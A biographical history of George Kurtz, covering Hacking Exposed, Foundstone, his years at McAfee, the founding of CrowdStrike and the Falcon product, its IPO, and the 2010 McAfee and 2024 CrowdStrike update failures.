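# George Kurtz: from Hacking Exposed and Foundstone to CrowdStrike

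## Testing by attack: Hacking Exposed and Foundstone, 1993 to 2004

George Kurtz (born 1970) is an American computer-security entrepreneur and the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects endpoints, meaning devices such as laptops and servers. He trained as an accountant, moved into security at Price Waterhouse in 1993 and later worked at Ernst & Young. In 1999 he published *Hacking Exposed* with two co-authors and started his first company, Foundstone. The antivirus company McAfee bought Foundstone in 2004 and made Kurtz its chief technology officer in 2009. He left in 2011, co-founded CrowdStrike in 2012 and took it public in 2019.

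### From accounting to break-ins

Kurtz earned an accounting degree from Seton Hall University in New Jersey and started at Price Waterhouse as a certified public accountant. In 1993 he joined the firm's new security group. The work overlapped with auditing, since auditors already checked whether a client's controls worked, and by then many of those controls were computer programs.

The group checked them with penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems, made to find vulnerabilities before real attackers do. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, such as a programming error in a mail server or a factory password that nobody changed. The tester agrees on limits with the client, tries to get in, and reports how far the attempt went and what would have stopped it.

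According to the profile printed with TWST's *George Kurtz* (2001), an interview for investors, Kurtz developed the methods that Price Waterhouse used worldwide for attacking networks, then led Ernst & Young's Security Profiling Services Group across the United States. The profile probably came from Foundstone, so the job titles are more reliable than the claim that he developed the methods. Ramsey (2003), an outsider, recalled in a post to a security mailing list that Kurtz was on the Ernst & Young team behind "Extreme Hacking", a five-day course for clients and prospective clients, and that he and several colleagues spent most of a year doing nothing but teaching it.

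The idea of testing security by attack predates all of this work. Kurtz's co-authors McClure and Scambray, in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* (2000), credited it to Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, two researchers who in 1993 had advised administrators to secure their own sites by breaking into them. By 1999, Kurtz and his colleagues had a routine for doing this and practice in teaching it to strangers.

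### What the book taught

McGraw-Hill published *Hacking Exposed: Network Security Secrets & Solutions* in September 1999. Kurtz wrote it with Joel Scambray and Stuart McClure, who had been a senior manager in the same Ernst & Young group and later founded the security company Cylance. The first edition had 484 pages in four parts, according to a review on the security site Attrition. The parts roughly follow the order in which an intruder works.

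The opening part, "Casing the Establishment", is about gathering information. Gumz, who reviewed the fourth edition for the magazine *ACM Queue*, described its three steps. The first is footprinting, in which the attacker builds a profile of the organisation from its domain names and the blocks of network addresses it owns. The second is scanning, which the book compares to "knocking on the walls to find the doors and windows". The third is enumeration, in which the attacker probes the services that answered for known weaknesses. None of these steps involves breaking in, but the Attrition reviewer thought this part of the book was a revelation for administrators, because they often had no idea how much anyone could learn from their machines.

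The second part of the first edition covered individual systems, with separate chapters for Windows, Novell and Unix so that readers could go straight to the system their office used. The third part covered the equipment that connects computers, including dial-up lines, routers and firewalls. The last part covered remote-access software and attacks that knock a service offline.

*Hacking Exposed* was designed to teach repair as well as attack. Milewski's (1999) launch notice for the book, sent from a Price Waterhouse address, included an endorsement from the researcher Mike Schiffman, who noted that every vulnerability in the book came with detailed countermeasures. An administrator could therefore try an attack on a machine, apply the fix and repeat the attack to see whether the fix had worked, a check that an ordinary manual of good practice doesn't provide.

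The book sold well enough to be revised repeatedly. The publisher advertised more than 220 new pages for the second edition and added a DVD to the fourth, in 2003. The seventh, published in July 2012, included a chapter called "Countermeasures Cookbook", according to O'Reilly's contents list for *Hacking Exposed 7*, and still had the same three names on the cover. The usual sales figure, more than 600,000 copies in more than 30 languages, comes from a 2017 newspaper profile of Kurtz, and a publisher's count would be better evidence.

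Later biographies have inflated Kurtz's part in writing the book. He was one of three authors, and the first edition listed McClure's name first. The 2001 profile in TWST described him as "co-authoring" the book, but CrowdStrike's *George Kurtz*, the company's page on its chief executive, states that he "authored the best-selling security book of all time". A biography at Stanford Law School has the same phrase, evidently from the same text, and the Carnegie Council calls him "the author".

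The sales claim is harder to settle. The publisher was already advertising the book as "the best-selling security book" in 2003, according to the blurb reproduced by AbeBooks, but neither the blurb nor any of the biographies gives sales figures for rival books. The World Economic Forum's *George Kurtz* more carefully calls him "co-author" of "one of the best selling security books of all time", which the evidence does support.

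### Whether such a book helps attackers

Marcus Ranum, who ran the security company Network Flight Recorder, wrote the foreword to the first edition of *Hacking Exposed*. Ten months later, in a speech at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, he attacked full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of vulnerabilities, and the people who write hacking tools and give them away. Neither of two news reports of the speech says he named the book, but his argument plainly applies to it.

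"Full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies," Ranum said in *Silence the best security policy* (Lemos, 2000). Script kiddies are attackers with little skill who run other people's programs. Ranum complained that there were now so many of them that defenders could no longer pick out the serious intruders. In February 2000, for example, attackers had knocked Yahoo, eBay and other large sites offline with tools written by a hobbyist in Germany. Ranum also asked, according to IT World Canada, "If full disclosure is working, why isn't the state of security improving?" He said software makers were fixing flaws no faster than before.

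McClure and Scambray answered three weeks later in their *InfoWorld* column. Kurtz did not sign it, though he presumably agreed with his co-authors. They argued that blame belongs to the person who misuses information, just as nobody holds a maker of steak knives liable for a stabbing. A ban, they said, would keep the knowledge from administrators who need it while attackers went on sharing it. They also doubted that attacks had multiplied by ten in five years. Even if they had, the number of machines on the Internet had multiplied by much more, so the risk to any one machine would have fallen.

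The arithmetic in that last reply is sound, but McClure and Scambray gave no counts of attacks or machines to support it. Ranum does not seem to have had any either.

The researcher Simple Nomad offered a different defence in his endorsement of the book, writing that "the underground already knows this stuff". This was surely true of skilled intruders, but it doesn't answer Ranum's complaint, which was about people who did not know and now had an easy way to find out. The book's companion website made this problem a little worse by offering scanning scripts and links to tools.

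Kurtz and his co-authors made a better argument when they said that showing an IT manager his own cracked password before asking for money works better than telling him the network is insecure. Readers had written to them about winning over their bosses this way. Letters from fans are weak evidence, but the claim is plausible, and penetration tests are sold the same way. Publishing an attack alongside its fix also helps defenders more than releasing a tool alone. Nobody in the dispute had measured how much it helped attackers. Eric Pulaski of the security firm BindView asked at the time how anyone could give the information to those managing risk without giving it to everyone else, and the book offered no way to do so.

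### Foundstone

Kurtz started Foundstone in October 1999, a month after *Hacking Exposed* came out. By CrowdStrike's account (2018), Ernst & Young had told him at 27 that he was too young to be a partner, so he left with several colleagues. According to the Stanford biography, he recruited the other six members of the founding team, including McClure.

At first the firm sold consulting, mainly penetration tests and other assessments, alongside training called "Ultimate Hacking", which drew on the book and looked much like the course Kurtz had taught at Ernst & Young. It added software later, and by February 2004 Kurtz was describing Foundstone as a software company supported by consulting and education (socalTECH, *George Kurtz, Foundstone*, 2004). He said technology and services had each brought in half of revenue in 2003, and he expected software's share to reach 65 percent in 2004 and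 eventually 70 percent. The company had 115 employees and had been profitable at points during 2003.

The move into software changed what the customer was buying. In a penetration test, skilled people spend a limited time trying to get into particular systems. They may combine several small flaws to prove there is a real way in, but the result describes the network only as it was that week, and the price rises with every day of work. A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks many machines for known flaws. It can check far more machines than a penetration test at little extra cost, but it usually cannot tell whether the flaws it finds would let an intruder in.

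A scan of a big company can produce thousands of findings, more than its staff can fix. Vulnerability management is the continuous cycle of finding, ranking and fixing vulnerabilities across an organisation, and it starts with the scan. Foundstone Enterprise, the main product, made an inventory of a customer's machines, scanned them and ranked the results. Add-on modules matched the findings against news of current threats and tracked the repairs. Kurtz said in the socalTECH interview that 90 percent of attacks used known vulnerabilities or faulty settings, and that 15 to 20 new vulnerabilities turned up every day. He was selling the product and named no source for either figure. If the second figure is even roughly right, an IT department faced between five and seven thousand new flaws a year, and the order in which it fixed them mattered a great deal.

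A hypothetical company has two machines with security flaws. The flaw in a lobby screen that shows visitors a map is rated 9 out of 10 for severity, because an attacker could take over the machine completely. The payroll server's flaw is rated only 6, because an attacker would need a valid login first. The company also rates each machine's importance from 1 to 5, giving the screen a 1 and the server a 5, and multiplies the two ratings. The screen scores 9 and the server 30, so the technicians repair the server first, even though its flaw is less severe.

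The ranking depends on accurate importance ratings. If the lobby screen is on the same internal network as the payroll server and someone has stored a payroll login on it, an attacker could use the screen to reach the server, and a rating of 1 is far too low. A penetration tester would probably discover this in an afternoon, but a scanner that checks each machine separately would not, which is a fair reason for one company to sell both penetration testing and scanners.

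Admirers credit Kurtz with creating vulnerability management, both the practice and the term. The claim appears in interviews and profiles of him from 2017 onwards, long after he sold Foundstone. Scanning tools, at least, existed before the company did. Internet Security Systems, one of Foundstone's main rivals, had sold a network scanner since the mid-1990s, and Farmer and Venema released a free one in 1995. Network Associates, later renamed McAfee, bought Secure Networks in 1998 and sold CyberCop Scanner, according to a contributor's biography in O'Reilly's *From the First Edition*.

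These products do not by themselves refute the claim that Kurtz invented vulnerability management, because scanning is only the first step of the cycle. But people writing in 2004 described Foundstone as one of several strong competitors. The research firm IDC already tracked a market for "vulnerability assessment and management" and called Foundstone one of its fastest-growing suppliers, at over 100 percent a year. The Register's *McAfee snatches Foundstone* (2004) named TruSecure as a competitor. In February 2004, Kurtz himself said only that he intended to be "one of the front runners". It is fair to say that he did much to package and popularise vulnerability management, but the only support for the claim that he invented it comes from his admirers.

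The current CrowdStrike biography also shifts the emphasis by describing Foundstone as "specializing in incident response", the work of investigating a break-in after it has happened. That is close to what CrowdStrike sells. Kurtz did not mention incident response in the 2004 interview, though he went through Foundstone's whole range of products and services.

In 2002 Foundstone sued NT Objectives, a company run by its former employee J.D. Glaser, alleging that one of its products copied Foundstone's FoundScan scanner. NT Objectives denied it. The next year, according to CRN's *Breach of Security*, a software trade association reportedly told Foundstone that it planned to pursue copyright claims over unlicensed programs on the company's computers. Foundstone vehemently denied the accusation. Kurtz cited an outside audit that had found more than 95 percent of Foundstone's software properly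 licensed, and he blamed the timing of the accusation on the dispute with NT Objectives.

### The sale to McAfee

On 16 August 2004 McAfee announced that it would buy Foundstone for $86 million in cash, "less various adjustments". The deal could not close until an antitrust review period expired, and McAfee expected to close within 60 days. It completed the purchase in October. The news service Zawya (2004) carried the completion release, which gave the same price, on 2 November.

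McAfee and Foundstone had been talking for months. In eWeek's *McAfee Buys Security Consulting Firm Foundstone*, officials at both companies said the main delay was that McAfee wanted to finish selling its businesses outside security first. The year before, McAfee had spent $220 million on two makers of intrusion-prevention systems, which try to block attacks as they arrive. Vince Rossi, McAfee's senior vice president of product management, admitted to Roberts (2004), in *McAfee to buy Foundstone for $86M*, that customers were getting little guidance on how best to use these systems. Foundstone's software would show which machines mattered most and which were exposed, and the blocking products could then shield those machines.

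Observers disagreed about what McAfee was paying for. TaoSecurity's *McAfee Buys Foundstone* (2004), a blog post by a former Foundstone consultant, concluded from the price that McAfee mainly wanted the technology. Sources close to the deal told eWeek that the consultants and the customer list had attracted McAfee. The list included more than 400 large organisations, among them AT&T and Motorola. McAfee's stated plans fit the blogger's view better, since nearly all of them concerned combining the products. However, Gartner analyst John Pescatore expected the consultants to improve a services group he considered unremarkable.

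The sale created a potential conflict of interest for Foundstone's consultants, because a penetration tester whose employer sells security products has a reason to find problems those products solve. Rossi and Kurtz both told Roberts that McAfee had promised not to press Foundstone's experts to recommend only its own technology. Most of the consultants stayed, and Kurtz continued to run the Foundstone business as McAfee's senior vice president of risk management.

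## From known malware to attackers' behaviour: McAfee and CrowdStrike, 2004 to 2019

### Seven years at McAfee

Kurtz joined McAfee in October 2004 and spent his first five years there in risk management, the side of the business that Foundstone had joined. He later became general manager of the Risk and Compliance unit. In October 2009 McAfee made him worldwide chief technology officer, a post he held for two years. Short biographies tend not to make this sequence clear. CrowdStrike's page on him lists his McAfee titles in one sentence without dates, so a reader could assume he had been in charge of McAfee's technology since 2004.

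The job was also narrower than its title suggests. McAfee's press release, *Security Industry Visionary to Lead New Office of the CTO* (2009), lists mostly outward-facing duties: speeches, the press, large customers, governments and help with acquisitions. Kurtz would pass on market trends and customer feedback to the product teams, but another executive, Bryan Barney, ran product operations. McAfee's chief executive, Dave DeWalt, credited Kurtz with helping Risk and Compliance grow by 60 percent in a year. That growth helps explain the promotion, though companies choose such figures to make themselves look good.

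### Signatures, and how Operation Aurora got past them

Kurtz now spoke for a company best known for antivirus software, which relied heavily on signatures, patterns taken from known malicious software. A signature can be made only after somebody's computer has been infected and a copy of the malicious file has reached the antivirus company. An analyst or a program then picks out something distinctive in the file, such as a run of bytes that no harmless program contains, and the company adds this pattern to a list it sends to customers. The antivirus program on each customer's computer compares files against the list, either as they open or during a scan of the whole disk, and blocks any that match.

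Matching files against known malware protects all but the early victims of a worm that hits a million machines. But it works badly against an attack built for one company, because the antivirus maker may never receive a copy of the file. An attacker can also buy the popular antivirus products, test a file against each of them and keep altering it until none detects it. Antivirus programs of the period also had some rules for files that looked suspicious, but an attacker could test against those too.

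Operation Aurora showed the weakness of relying on malware signatures. In January 2010 Google disclosed that intruders, apparently from China, had broken into its network. They had also targeted several dozen other companies. The attackers used an undisclosed flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so there was no fix to install. McAfee could write signatures once it had samples of the malware, but by then the intruders had been inside some networks for weeks.

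Kurtz's part was to explain the attack to the public. Two days after Google's disclosure, he announced the browser flaw on McAfee's blog, and he was still giving interviews about Aurora that September. Others did most of the research. International Business Times credited Dmitri Alperovitch, McAfee's vice president of threat research, with naming the operation, and his team with identifying the malware. Kurtz later listed Aurora among "investigations we have led", which is fair only if "we" includes Alperovitch.

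### Why he left

Kurtz resigned in October 2011, a month after Alperovitch quietly left. Neither gave a reason at the time. They left about eight months after Intel completed its $7.68 billion purchase of McAfee, according to CRN's *McAfee Promotes Senior VP McClure To Global CTO*. Stuart McClure, Kurtz's co-author on *Hacking Exposed*, succeeded him.

Kurtz now says that, while he was McAfee's chief technology officer, he watched the passenger next to him on an aeroplane wait 15 minutes for the company's software to start up on a laptop. He concluded that McAfee needed a new design that did most of the work in the cloud, on the supplier's computers, which customers reach over the Internet. According to the summary of his account in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Creating a $65B+ Company*, McAfee showed no interest because it was busy selling itself.

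Nobody can check the story about the laptop. If McAfee turned him down because of the sale, it did so before the deal closed in February 2011, and he stayed for at least eight months afterwards. He gave a plainer reason for leaving in a 2022 public interview for Goldman Sachs' *Talks at GS*, saying that after a big company buys yours, "you don't call the shots".

He had given a different account in 2015. *Standing up at the gates of hell*, a *Fortune* profile (Hackett, 2015), reports that while visiting McAfee's customers, Kurtz came to believe that they needed software aimed at intruders' techniques more than they needed another antivirus product. This account is about what security software should look for, and it is compatible with the laptop story, which is about where the software should do its work. CrowdStrike's product combined both ideas.

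### The founding of CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's founding is better dated to 2011, although some sources give February 2012, when Kurtz announced the company to the public. According to CrowdStrike's prospectus for its 2019 share sale, CrowdStrike, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware in August 2011, and its parent, CrowdStrike Holdings, in November.

The August date doesn't quite fit Kurtz's own account, because he was still at McAfee then. He wrote in CrowdStrike (2012), the launch announcement, that his few months at the private equity firm Warburg Pincus had pushed him back into start-ups. He joined the firm in November 2011 as an "executive in residence", which BusinessTech's *Ex-McAfee execs start security firm, CrowdStrike* (2012) describes as a post for chief executives in waiting. Either the plan was further along than the announcement implied, or Warburg Pincus, which held shares in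 the company formed in August, had set up a legal shell in advance. The prospectus doesn't show which.

CrowdStrike's launch announcement gave its first funding round as $26 million, and socalTECH (2013) repeated that figure a year later. The rival figure of $25 million probably comes from Kurtz, who likes to joke that he raised "25 million" with 25 slides and should have written 30. Warburg Pincus "led" the round, so it may not have provided all $26 million. It also promised money for later rounds, according to *Crowdstrike*, its page on the investment.

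Kurtz chose CrowdStrike's backers with Foundstone in mind. He told Goldman Sachs that he hadn't particularly wanted to sell Foundstone, but its investors had decided based on what suited their own funds. This time he wanted investors whose own success did not depend on his company.

CrowdStrike had three founders. Kurtz, as president and chief executive, raised the money, hired the early staff and sold the product. Alperovitch was chief technology officer and led the company's public work on identifying attackers. Gregg Marston was chief financial officer, as he had been at Foundstone. Marston had left that post by September 2015, when Burt Podbere took over, while Alperovitch stayed until February 2020. Kurtz credits the first employee, an architect named Dave, with design decisions that the company still relied on 11 years later.

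### How Falcon works

CrowdStrike released a threat-intelligence service, which tells customers about the groups likely to attack them, in 2012. Falcon followed in June 2013. It consists of a sensor, a small program on each endpoint, and analysis in the cloud. By the time of the 2019 prospectus the two worked together like this:

1. The sensor records events on the endpoint, such as a program starting, the program that launched it, the files it opens and the network addresses it contacts.
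2. It checks these events on the spot and can block an attack without waiting for the cloud, so it still gives some protection when the computer is offline.
3. It sends the events to a database called Threat Graph, which links them to each other and to events from other customers.
4. Algorithms, some of them using machine learning, search the combined record for sequences that suggest an attack, and human analysts hunt through it as well. What they learn from one customer's intruder goes into protecting all the others.

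Falcon can therefore stop a sequence of actions even if every file involved is new or harmless. CrowdStrike calls such a sequence an "indicator of attack" and calls a signature an "indicator of compromise". The company reported that Threat Graph handled more than a trillion events a week and made over 91 million indicator-of-attack decisions a minute. A trillion events a week is about 99 million a minute, so the system made roughly one decision per event.

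The version that went on sale in 2013 did less. It mainly helped customers see what an intruder was doing, and Warburg Pincus aptly compares it to a digital video recorder for computer activity. CrowdStrike didn't launch its antivirus replacement, Falcon Prevent, until 2017.

Suppose a spy wants a small turbine manufacturer's drawings. He emails an accounts clerk a Word document disguised as an invoice. When she opens it, the document starts PowerShell, a built-in Windows tool that administrators use to automate their work. PowerShell fetches instructions from the Internet and runs them in memory without saving a file. The instructions extract an administrator's password from the computer's memory. The spy then logs in to the file server, packs the drawings into an archive and sends it abroad.

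A signature scanner detects no part of this attack. The document matches no known malware because the spy wrote it that morning, and PowerShell is a genuine Microsoft program. The instructions are never saved as a file, so there is nothing on the disk to scan, and the login to the server uses a valid password.

The Falcon sensor records that Word started PowerShell, which opening an invoice should not cause. PowerShell then contacts an unfamiliar address and tries to read the part of memory that holds passwords. Each event might be innocent, but together they look like theft, so the sensor stops PowerShell before the spy has the password. If the same address appeared in an attack on another customer last week, the cloud analysis has more evidence.

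The spy would be harder to detect if he already had the administrator's password, perhaps from an earlier break-in elsewhere. He could log in during office hours and copy the drawings as any employee might. Falcon might flag an unusual time or location, but there would be much less suspicious activity to detect. Administrators also write scripts that do unusual things, so rules strict enough to catch every spy would often interrupt legitimate work. Falcon also records nothing on computers that don't have its sensor installed.

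Pooling data across customers was central to the design but hard to sell at first. Kurtz recalls a Swiss bank that liked everything about Falcon except the cloud and insisted on a version it could run on its own machines. He refused to build one, and by his account the bank became a big customer two years later. The cloud also made installation fast. Hackett reported that CrowdStrike set up a financial firm with 77,000 devices in two hours.

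### Did customers have an adversary problem?

In the launch announcement, Kurtz told companies that had lost their secrets that "they have an adversary problem", not a malware problem. He argued that security firms were studying the gun when they should have been studying the person who fired it. The slogan combines several claims, some better supported than others.

Kurtz claimed that malware is disposable, which is largely right. Attackers can alter a file with little effort, and Aurora had just shown how little a list of old files helps against a new one. CrowdStrike later reported that 46 percent of Falcon's detections in the quarter to January 2019 involved no malware, only the misuse of legitimate tools. That figure covers only what one company's product caught, so it doesn't measure attacks overall, and the other 54 percent of detections did involve malware. Some vulnerabilities are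 also not disposable. An unpublished flaw in a major browser is hard to find, and an attacker who uses it widely will probably lose it.

He also claimed that a well-financed, determined attacker "will always get in". Long intrusions at Nortel, the Canadian telecoms company, and at the 72 organisations targeted in Operation Shady RAT show that such attackers often did. "Always" is impossible to test, since anyone can say that an attacker who failed was not determined enough. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his own 2004 figure that 90 percent of attacks used known vulnerabilities or faulty settings. If that was true, most companies could have kept out most intruders, whoever they were, by fixing these flaws promptly. His claim fits the minority of organisations that a foreign intelligence service is determined to steal from.

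The most important claim for Falcon was that attackers change their tools quickly but their methods slowly. An intruder has to look around, find passwords and move from machine to machine, and people get used to doing this in a particular way. If defenders can recognise those habits, the intruder has to retrain, which takes more effort than recompiling a file. Kurtz gave an example in 2015, when he said that a Chinese group CrowdStrike called Hurricane Panda had found traces of Falcon on an infected machine and fled. This is a single case reported by the seller. It suggests that Falcon made that break-in harder, although the group may have moved on to a victim without Falcon.

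The weakest part of the argument is attribution, working out who is behind an attack. Kurtz called it "the key strategic piece missing" from existing security products. It can help a company decide what to guard, because a group that steals turbine designs is unlikely to want the payroll. But the sensor in the turbine company's office would stop PowerShell regardless of who had sent the invoice. Falcon's design supports the case for watching behaviour, but gives very little support to the claim that customers need to know who attacked them.

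### Naming the attackers: the Democratic Party breach

CrowdStrike's best-known attribution came in 2016, after the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, asked it to investigate a break-in. In June the company announced that two groups it called Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear, both tied to Russian intelligence, had been in the committee's network. Alperovitch was the public face of the investigation, and US intelligence agencies agreed with the company that Moscow had interfered in the election, as Hackett (2017) noted in a profile of him.

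A false conspiracy theory later claimed that CrowdStrike belonged to a Ukrainian, had framed Russia and had hidden the committee's server in Ukraine. President Trump brought up the company in his July 2019 call with Ukraine's president, and Fortune (2019) soon explained to its readers what CrowdStrike was. CrowdStrike is American, and its largest shareholder before the share sale was Warburg Pincus. The committee had more than a hundred servers, so there was no single machine to hide. The FBI had asked to examine the servers itself but ended up relying on what CrowdStrike shared, which probably helped the theory spread.

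A second report, from December 2016, is a fairer reason for doubt. CrowdStrike wrote that Fancy Bear had planted malware in an app used by Ukrainian artillery crews, and that this had contributed to heavy losses of guns. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, objected that CrowdStrike had misused the institute's figures, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied the losses. CrowdStrike revised the report. The Associated Press later found that Fancy Bear had targeted the app's developer. CrowdStrike seems to have been right that Fancy Bear was interested in the app, but wrong about the effect on Ukraine's artillery.

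### The dispute with NSS Labs

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs for testing Falcon without its permission. NSS, a firm in Austin, Texas, tested security products and sold the results. CrowdStrike had paid it for private tests, thought them badly flawed and declined to take part in a public comparison. NSS included Falcon anyway, using access obtained through a third party.

CrowdStrike sued in federal court in Delaware to stop NSS from publishing its test results. It argued that NSS had broken the terms of Falcon's licence and that the test was incomplete, with protective features switched off. NSS answered that buyers needed independent results and that sellers should not choose who tests their products. The judge declined to block publication, and within days NSS released a report that rated Falcon poorly. In 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike and other security companies, accusing them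 of conspiring to restrict testing.

The two sides settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS withdrew its report and conceded that the results were inaccurate because it had not properly enabled Falcon's blocking features. That concession supports CrowdStrike's account of the test, but a second test with the features on would have been stronger evidence. NSS also had a point about licence terms that restrict testing, because they leave buyers dependent on the seller's own numbers, such as the 46 percent above.

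### Going public

The settlement came a few weeks before CrowdStrike sold shares to the public, and the prospectus of 11 June 2019 does not list the dispute among the company's legal proceedings. That section describes only one case, a challenge by the credit-scoring company FICO to the trademark "Falcon". The prospectus also contains the first audited financial results that CrowdStrike made public. The company's financial years end on 31 January.

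| | Year to January 2017 | Year to January 2018 | Year to January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $52.7 million | $118.8 million | $249.8 million |
| Revenue growth | not given | 125% | 110% |
| Net loss | $91.3 million | $135.5 million | $140.1 million |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 173% | 114% | 56% |
| ARR at year end | $58.8 million | $141.3 million | $312.7 million |

ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is the yearly value of a company's current subscription contracts. It exceeded CrowdStrike's revenue because the company was adding customers quickly, and many had paid for only part of a year. CrowdStrike had 2,516 subscription customers in January 2019, twice as many as a year earlier, including 44 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue. It lost money mainly because it spent heavily on finding customers. Sales and marketing cost $172.7 million in the last year, about double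 what it spent on research and development.

CrowdStrike sold 18 million shares at $34 each and raised $612 million before fees. Kurtz controlled about 19 million shares, mostly through trusts, or 10.4 percent of the company before the sale. Warburg Pincus had 30.2 percent. The existing shares carried ten votes each and the new ones carried one, so the sale barely reduced the existing owners' control, and Kurtz kept 10.1 percent of the votes.

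The shares began trading on 12 June and closed that day at $58, about 70 percent above the offer price, as Converge Digest reported. Two valuations of the company circulate as a result. The 196.7 million shares in existence after the sale were worth $6.69 billion at the offer price, which some accounts round down to $6.6 billion, and $11.4 billion at the first day's close. Kurtz's holding was worth about $650 million at the offer price and $1.1 billion at the close. Both company valuations exclude some 30 million stock options and share awards, mostly for staff, and would be higher if they included them.

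## Software that updates itself: the failures of 2010 and 2024

### Why one bad file can stop so many computers

To stop PowerShell before it reads a password, a security program must detect PowerShell starting and be able to block it. Windows doesn't let ordinary programs do this to each other. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls all of them, so makers of security software put part of their product there, as a driver that runs with the kernel's privileges. Falcon's driver also loads early during startup. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this lets it catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

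Mistakes do more damage in the kernel. If a word processor tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows closes the word processor, but if a driver does it, Windows stops the whole machine and shows a blue error screen.

Security software also changes unusually often. A content update sends new detection data to installed security software without replacing the program. McAfee issued one almost every day in 2010. Kurtz's promise that an attack on one Falcon customer would help protect all the others depended on sending such data out fast, because customers are exposed until they receive it. But sending updates quickly leaves little time to check them. Each new version of Falcon's Windows sensor goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the content files that exist at the time, but files released later reach the kernel without those tests.

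### McAfee's update of April 2010

At six in the morning Pacific time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released DAT 5958, a virus signature file. Its signature for the W32/Wecorl.a virus also matched svchost.exe, a Windows system program that runs many background services, including networking. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software blocked and quarantined svchost.exe. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* warned that this would shut the machine down and could cause a blue screen. Many computers restarted repeatedly.

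Companies used McAfee's ePolicyOrchestrator to update all their computers from one place. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the tool probably spread the bad file faster. It could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connections, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

Nobody published a reliable count of the computers hit. Barry McPherson, McAfee's head of technical support, first said the update had affected less than half of one percent of corporate accounts. CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* reported that he changed this to "a small percentage" a day later, after customers had replied with their own counts. One said the update had hit more than 400 of the 850 users at his site. The original figure may still have been true, since an account is a whole company and a few large ones could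 have many computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cited reports of 50,000 computers hit at one multinational. Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs* gave a figure of 8,000 out of 25,000 at the University of Michigan's medical school. A total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible, though later articles often say millions without giving a source. eWeek reported that emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries.

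McAfee's explanation also changed. A spokesman said on the day that the file had passed quality testing. McPherson then said a recent change to the company's test set-up had let the fault through. A McAfee engineer later gave more detail to a room of angry customers, one of whom described it in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010). The engineer said a colleague had altered the test set-up to match a government defence customer's computers and nobody had changed it back, so the tests did not show what the file would do to Service Pack 3. This account is second-hand, but it fits what McPherson said in public.

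The Gartner analyst John Pescatore, who had no inside information, saw a second fault. He told IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* that the software should have given a warning before removing svchost.exe. McAfee promised three rounds of testing for each DAT and a list of system files that its software would leave alone. The engineer admitted that the company had lacked a quick way to withdraw a bad file. He suggested that customers could protect themselves by trying each update on a few machines first or by waiting for others to find the problems. The blogger reasonably asked what would happen if everybody waited.

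### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis traces the 2024 failure to February of that year, when version 7.11 of the sensor gained a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's staff described each suspicious use of a pipe by filling in a template with 21 fields. The sensor was meant to compare each field with a value taken from the computer, but its code supplied only 20 values.

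For five months this did no harm. Every description had a wildcard in field 21, which allowed any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new descriptions in a file numbered 291, and one of them required a particular value in field 21. The next time Windows reported activity on a pipe, the sensor tried to read the twenty-first entry in a list of 20. It found unrelated data there, treated it as a memory address and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

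Several checks should have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated tests during development, but all of them had a wildcard in field 21. The program that checked each content file before release relied on the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so it missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike stress-tested the new template with one trial description, also full of wildcards, and did not test later descriptions on the sensor before sending them to customers. The sensor did not check the length of its list before reading from it. This routine check would have prevented the crash despite the other mistakes.

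File 291 was configuration data and not code, as CrowdStrike stresses. The distinction matters less than it sounds, because mishandled data can crash a program as badly as new code can.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that started up later were safe, but those that had already crashed often crashed again when they restarted, because the driver loaded early and read the same file before the computer could download a replacement. Some recovered after several restarts on a wired network. On the rest, a technician had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential drivers, and delete the file. If a computer's disk was encrypted, the technician also had to type in its 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

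Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the world's total. Large organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals, owned most of them. Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights that day. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. The estimate excludes smaller companies and the rest of the world, so the full cost was higher. By 29 July about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows sensors were back online.

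### What Kurtz said and did

Kurtz posted his first statement on X early that Friday morning. He wrote that Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, that this was "not a security incident or cyberattack" and that CrowdStrike had found the problem and deployed a fix. He did not apologise. In *CEO at cybersecurity firm that caused a global outage forgot to apologize* (Boyle, 2024), the crisis adviser Davia Temin said that the post read as if lawyers had scrubbed it, and that ChatGPT did a better job of appearing to care.

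The post's use of the word "fix" was a worse fault. CrowdStrike had stopped the file from crashing more computers, but this did not repair the many that could no longer start. An administrator with a thousand of those would have found the post useless, if not insulting.

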